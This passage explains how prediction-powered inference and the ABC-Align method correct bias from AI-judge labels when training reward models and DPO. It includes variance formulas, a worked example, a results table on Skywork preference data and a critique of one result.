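The correction to the DPO loss described earlier is closely related to prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method for subtracting a machine labeller's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the method's simplest form:

corrected share = judge's share − average of (judge's label − human label)

The first term comes from the large set and the second from pairs that both the judge and people have labelled. Suppose a judge picks the blunt answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge picks the blunt answer 60% of the time and people pick it 70% of the time. The judge's share minus the human share is −10 points, and subtracting this from the 60% in the large set gives a corrected share of 70%.

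The variance of this estimate is

p(1 − p) / n + [d − (θ − p)²] / m

where p is the judge's true share, θ the human share and d the rate at which they disagree. The large set has n pairs and the human-labelled set has m. If the judge and people disagree on 14% of pairs, the margin of error is 3.3 points, compared with 4.0 points for the 500 human labels alone. For a judge at 40% that disagrees with people on 40% of pairs, the margin is 5.0 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Additional machine labels reduce only the first term. The second sets a minimum error that only more human labels, or a better judge, can lower.

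Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Their method corrects each training step and varies the strength of the correction. With unlimited machine labels, the best strength is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the bias that the machine labels introduce into the step, n is now the number of human labels used in the step, and S/n is the noise that remains after full correction. As B grows, a rises from near 0, where training relies mostly on machine labels, toward 1, which is full correction.

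The method was tested on Skywork's earlier preference data, with 5% of the labels treated as trusted and the rest of the data labeled by another model, the teacher. The table shows the reward models' accuracy. The unbiased method fully corrects the teacher's bias.

| Teacher's agreement with the trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Simple pooling | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
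| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

With the two weakest teachers, simple pooling was worse than discarding the machine labels. The last row also raises a doubt about ABC-Align's advantage, because accuracy rose by five points with a teacher whose labels agreed only at chance level and so should have contributed no information. Frankel and colleagues describe the trusted labels as human, but most labels in the Skywork dataset came from models.

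To test the corrected DPO loss in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. The correction recovered 92% of the win rate that ordinary DPO lost because of the bad labels. It recovered only 60% when a small Qwen model supplied the poor labels and a larger one supplied labels in place of people. Random reversals have the same average effect on every kind of pair, so a small sample can measure them well. A real judge may be wrong about tact but right about arithmetic, so the human sample has to include enough pairs of each kind.
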